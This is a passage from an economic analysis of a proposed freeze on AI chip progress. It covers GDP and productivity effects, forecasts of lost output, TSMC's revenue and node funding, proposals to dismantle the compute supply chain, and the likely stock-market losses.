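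The Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then allow for trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* gives their results. In the first quarter of 2026, AI-related spending added 0.73 percentage points to an annualised growth rate of 2.1%, after net imports of computers and parts had taken away 0.45 points. In the previous quarter the same spending was worth 0.75 points before imports and only 0.14 after them. (Much of the software and many of the computers have nothing to do with AI, so the label is generous.)

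Those rates look large because they are annualised. An annualised 0.73 points for one quarter adds about 0.18% to GDP, and the two quarters together add about 0.2%. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, finds a similar effect using the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. In that simulation, the whole buildout has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock-market boom. The model also accounts for higher interest rates, which hold back housing and other investment when the economy is near full employment.

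None of these figures measures the cost of a freeze. Companies could go on building data centres with existing chips, and if they stopped, the builders and electricians could eventually find other work. A sudden stop in construction might well cause a recession, but the lasting loss would be what people would have produced with better AI, which Furman's simulation leaves out.

### Little sign of AI in the productivity statistics so far

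Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on total US productivity is still small, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard workers and machines are used, that grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

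Comparisons between industries are a little more encouraging. Soto and colleagues find faster productivity growth in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and information, but those industries already had much the same lead. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, instead use prices as a shortcut to TFP, as Oliner and colleagues did.

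They compared the quarter of industries that use AI most with the rest, before and after the start of 2022. From then on, prices in the AI-intensive group grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the model would otherwise predict. TFP can't explain all of the difference, because labour and materials also added less to prices in those industries.

The result held when Highfill and Samuels used early adopters from 2018 instead. But it covers only 2022 and 2023, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nearly half the "AI" period came before most people had used a chatbot. Energy and food prices also rose steeply in 2022, which probably raised prices more in industries that happen to use little AI. Highfill and Samuels say they have not shown causation.

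The productivity gains AI has already produced would survive a freeze, because the chips and models behind them would still exist. The debate over the cost of a freeze is therefore almost entirely about the future.

### How much future growth depends on better AI chips

At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise US TFP by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He multiplied two small numbers, the share of work that AI could profitably do and the saving on each task. If we include the extra investment that higher TFP brings, as in the earlier steady-state calculation, output rises by about 1% over the decade, or 0.1 percentage points a year.

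In 2023 the Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani forecast a far larger gain, with AI adding about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years once about half of businesses had adopted it. They assumed that AI would take over many more tasks and that displaced workers would find other productive jobs.

A freeze would take away only the part of these gains that requires better chips. The figures in the table come from the earlier formula for lost output, assuming a $33 trillion economy and gains that start now.

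| Share of AI's gains that needs better chips | Output lost after ten years, low forecast | Output lost after ten years, high forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% ($65 billion a year) | 3.0% ($1.0 trillion a year) |
| 50% | 0.5% ($165 billion a year) | 7.2% ($2.4 trillion a year) |
| 80% | 0.8% ($265 billion a year) | 11.3% ($3.7 trillion a year) |

The loss is about fifteen times as large under the high forecast as under the low one, and about four times as large in the bottom row as in the top. A person who accepts Acemoglu's forecast can therefore regard a freeze as cheap whatever the answer to the question about chips, but under the high forecast that answer changes the loss by trillions of dollars.

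One argument for the top row is that algorithms are improving faster than chips. At the rates used earlier, better algorithms triple what a dollar of computing can do each year, and better chips add another 30%, for a combined factor of 3.9. Without better chips, it would take ten years to make about as much progress as we would otherwise make in eight. If productivity rises with the logarithm of computing, as performance did in the scientific fields discussed earlier, a freeze would eliminate about a fifth of the productivity gains.

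Cheaper models also make the top row more plausible. Krugman, in *The chips are down*, suggests that Chinese models, which do far less computation than the leading American ones, might still deliver most of the productivity benefits. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, an essay in favour of a slowdown, argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do. If that's right, the first few years of a freeze would cost very little. But the essay gives no data for this claim, and models have kept improving so quickly that claims about "current" ones soon go out of date.

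The weak assumption here is that software would keep improving at its old pace. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on large clusters of chips. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the announcement of Plan A, estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. No study supports that number, but if it is roughly right, freezing the chips would slow software progress too, and the loss would be nearer the figure in the bottom row.

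Companies could still scale up by buying more chips of the same design. The AI computing capacity added each year has been doubling every nine months, or growing 2.5 times a year. If better chips account for a factor of 1.3, extra spending must account for the other 1.9. So in the short run a freeze would slow the growth of computing but not come close to stopping it. But spending can't nearly double every year for long. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the planned US buildout would take 3.6% of GDP a year until 2032, a larger share than the railway or electrification booms. Once spending levels off, better chips would, without a freeze, be the main source of further hardware growth.

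Neither forecast in the table allows for AI that can replace most workers. Plan A, as Zvi describes it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, includes explosive economic growth well before 2040. Anyone who expects such growth would put the forgone output far above $3.7 trillion a year. They might also see the delay as the whole purpose of the freeze, since the AI that would produce this growth is the AI they worry about.

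### Whether a freeze would make phones cheaper

AI chips and ordinary chips come from many of the same factories, and two opposite predictions follow from this. The optimistic one is that a freeze would release capacity and lower the price of other devices:

1. AI chips compete with phones and laptops for memory, silicon wafers and factory time.
2. AI companies would buy fewer chips if the chips stopped improving.
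3. Manufacturers could use the freed capacity to make ordinary chips.
4. Competition would make them pass on the savings.

AI chips compete with other products for manufacturing capacity, as the memory shortage has shown. Prices would probably respond quickly to a freeze. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that open-market memory prices would move immediately if the largest data-centre companies cut their orders. Memory lines can also switch products. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, according to Micron, so giving up one gigabyte of HBM would make room for about three gigabytes of phone memory. TSMC's advanced packaging lines, which join AI processors to their HBM, would be much less useful to phone makers.

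The trouble is with the idea that AI companies would buy less, because a freeze leaves them free to order as many chips as they like. Without it, a dollar would buy about 3.7 times as much AI computing after five years, at 30% a year. How much companies would spend under a freeze depends on how strongly demand responds to price:

| Extra computing bought when the price falls 1% | Spending on AI computing after five years of a freeze, relative to the baseline |
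|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% higher |
| 1% | the same |
| 1.2% | 23% lower |

Demirer and colleagues estimated slightly above 1% for language models. At that level, AI companies would spend almost as much on frozen chips as they would have on better ones and would use almost as many wafers, so very little capacity would shift to phones.

Orders could still fall, because without a new generation of chips a company could run its existing ones until they broke. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026) describes the boom as one in which companies have to keep buying each new generation of equipment to get its benefits. Investors might also stop paying for data centres if they no longer expected much better AI. Plan S, the complete shutdown that Plan A describes as an alternative, does include weaker demand for chips, but in that plan governments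 freeze AI's abilities as well as the hardware. A cap on the number of AI chips would release capacity much more reliably than a freeze on their quality.

### Who pays for new nodes

The pessimistic prediction starts from the same shared factories:

1. A new node costs billions of dollars to develop and each factory costs tens of billions, so manufacturers need customers who will pay more for better chips.
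2. AI companies are the customers most willing to pay.
3. Under a freeze, AI chips could no longer use new nodes.
4. Manufacturers would therefore introduce new nodes later, and phones and laptops would improve more slowly.

A commentary in Fortune (2025) supports the first half of this argument. It warns that a collapse of the AI boom would hurt chipmakers, because customers outside AI are reluctant to buy more expensive chips. Intel provided stronger evidence in July 2025, when it told investors that it might abandon its next major node, 14A, if it couldn't find a large outside customer.

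TSMC is the better test because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. The figures below come from its reports to investors, and the dollar amounts for AI are calculated from the percentages it gave.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $76 billion | $122 billion |
| AI accelerators' share | a few percent | just under 20% |
| Revenue from everything else | over $70 billion | about $100 billion |
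| Capital spending | $36 billion | $41 billion |
| Node that entered volume production | 3 nm | 2 nm |

In 2022, then, TSMC brought out a new node and spent nearly half its revenue on factories and equipment with hardly any help from AI. In 2025 its capital spending was about 41% of its revenue from everything other than AI accelerators, a smaller burden than in 2022. Smartphones alone brought in 29% of revenue, more than AI accelerators did. So the claim that only AI companies can pay for new nodes was wrong as recently as last year. (AI also sells ordinary server processors and networking chips, which TSMC counts separately. Including them would make the AI share larger.)

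The order in which companies adopt nodes supports the same conclusion. Apple put a 5 nm chip in a phone in 2020, and Nvidia's H100 followed on a version of that node in 2022. Apple's first 3 nm phone came in 2023, about three years before Nvidia's first 3 nm data-centre GPU. Phones also reached 2 nm first. Phone buyers have paid for the early, expensive years of each node, while orders from AI companies have kept the factories full later.

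This is changing quickly. In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52–56 billion that year, more than half of its 2025 revenue from everything except AI accelerators. It also expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by more than 50% a year until 2029, and its total revenue by about 25% a year. On those forecasts, AI accelerators would bring in nearly half of its revenue by 2029. TSMC's roadmap is starting to reflect this shift. A16, a node scheduled for late 2026, delivers power through the back of the chip, a feature TSMC recommends mainly for data-centre processors. A14, due in 2028, is for phones as well.

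An AI-chip freeze in 2026 would probably cancel or delay a node like A16 and leave A14 with fewer customers. Phone and laptop makers could still support new nodes, but perhaps less often. If new nodes arrived every four years instead of every three, a 10% yearly fall in the price of ordinary computing would slow to 7.6%. After ten years, computing would cost 30% more than without the freeze, compared with 2.9 times as much under a full halt.

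An extra year between nodes would do a quarter as much damage as a halt, measured on a log scale. The middle estimate for a halt is a loss of 0.4 points of growth a year, so the loss here would be 0.1 points a year, or 1% of output after ten years. The extra year is a guess, and the loss would be larger if the freeze came in 2030, after chipmakers had come to rely on AI for half their sales.

Both predictions can come true, one after the other. If AI orders did fall, memory makers would look for other buyers, and phones would get cheaper in the first year or two. Phones would then improve more slowly for as long as the freeze lasted.

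### The claim that only the AI industry would suffer

The strongest claim that other computing would be fine comes from a reader's comment on *AI 2040*, and it concerns a much more drastic policy than freezing AI chips. The commenter asked why governments willing to carry out Plan A could not dismantle the whole supply chain for AI computing. They would destroy many existing GPUs, the chip factories, the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits and the equipment for building those machines, and would break up the teams of engineers. The commenter thought this "wouldn't have huge effects outside the AI industry", although it would cause a huge stock-market crash and require expensive compensation.

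The AI researcher David Krueger had made a similar argument in April in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026). He writes that if a decade of progress in AI hardware were undone, consumers would mainly lose AI itself, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently.

The replies to the commenter mostly concerned security. In one, someone from the Plan A side called dismantling plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would be far more powerful in a world with few other chips. The commenter answered that spies would probably discover such a project and that most GPUs wear out after about five years. Nobody directly tested the economic claim, but the person from the Plan A side suggested a very large effect by imagining a 2040 in which the economy had recovered and people had "learned to live without computers".

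Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* takes the opposite view, that destruction would be costly. Plan A relies on each country being able to destroy the other's data centres if it cheats, but Forethought expects governments to hesitate because the economic damage would be "certain and enormous". This prediction is about a later world full of robots and AI-run factories, so it applies less to dismantling the industry today. Forethought leans towards banning new computing capacity and new chip factories at the start, which would spare the existing ones.

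TSMC's sales contradict the commenter's claim. Its 5 nm and 3 nm lines, which depend on EUV machines, brought in about 60% of its wafer revenue in 2025, while AI accelerators brought in just under 20% of its total revenue. Roughly two-thirds of the revenue from those lines must come from phones, laptops, ordinary servers and other products. The newest ordinary memory is also made with EUV. Destroying the factories would leave all those buyers competing for chips from older plants, which have far too little capacity to supply them.

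Dismantling advanced factories would reduce the supply of chips, so estimates for a war over Taiwan are relevant here, though they are a poor guide to a halt in chip progress. Bloomberg Economics expects such a war to reduce production in industries that directly use chips. That fall alone would lower world output by 3–4%, or about $4 trillion a year, before counting those industries' suppliers. A planned closure could do less damage, because companies would have time to stockpile chips and redesign products for older nodes, but it could also do more, because it would remove advanced factories everywhere, not only in Taiwan.

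Krueger is partly right about consumers, since many are content with an old phone. But desktop processors' performance per dollar roughly tripled during the 2010s, and people content with a five-year-old phone still need someone to make a replacement when it breaks.

### The likely loss on the stock market

The commenter guessed that announcing Plan A would lower share prices 30–50% as much as announcing that governments would dismantle the supply chain. Plan A begins with a temporary shutdown, and investors would not know whether it would end. Another reader objected that this guess makes the two policies look too similar, because if AI would bring enormous growth, delaying it by a century would be much worse for shareholders than delaying it by a decade. At a real interest rate of 2%, income loses 18% of its present value if it arrives ten years late and 86% if it arrives a hundred years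 late, nearly five times as much.

A freeze would be milder than either policy, because AI companies could keep their chips and buy more, but share prices could still fall a lot. If a freeze took a third off the $14 trillion combined market value of TSMC's ten biggest customers, shareholders would lose $4.7 trillion. Economists often assume that households cut their yearly spending by about 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. If Americans owned all the shares, that would reduce their spending by about $140 billion a year, or 0.4% of US GDP.

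Other estimates are similar. Furman's model is roughly symmetric, so GDP would fall by about 0.6% if the buildout ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, and it would fall faster than it rose. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that a 7% fall in US share prices in the second half of 2026 would have stopped household wealth from growing that year and taken about two-thirds of a percentage point off GDP growth. These are recession-sized risks for an economy growing at 2%, but their effects would fade within a few years.

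Debt could make the crash much worse. The biggest technology companies now spend more on AI than their operations bring in, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes how they fill the gap with leases, private loans and special-purpose companies that hide who owes what. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, the losses would spread to banks and insurers. These lenders' collateral is mostly chips, which normally lose value as soon as Nvidia sells something better, so a freeze would help them in one respect by keeping better chips off the market.
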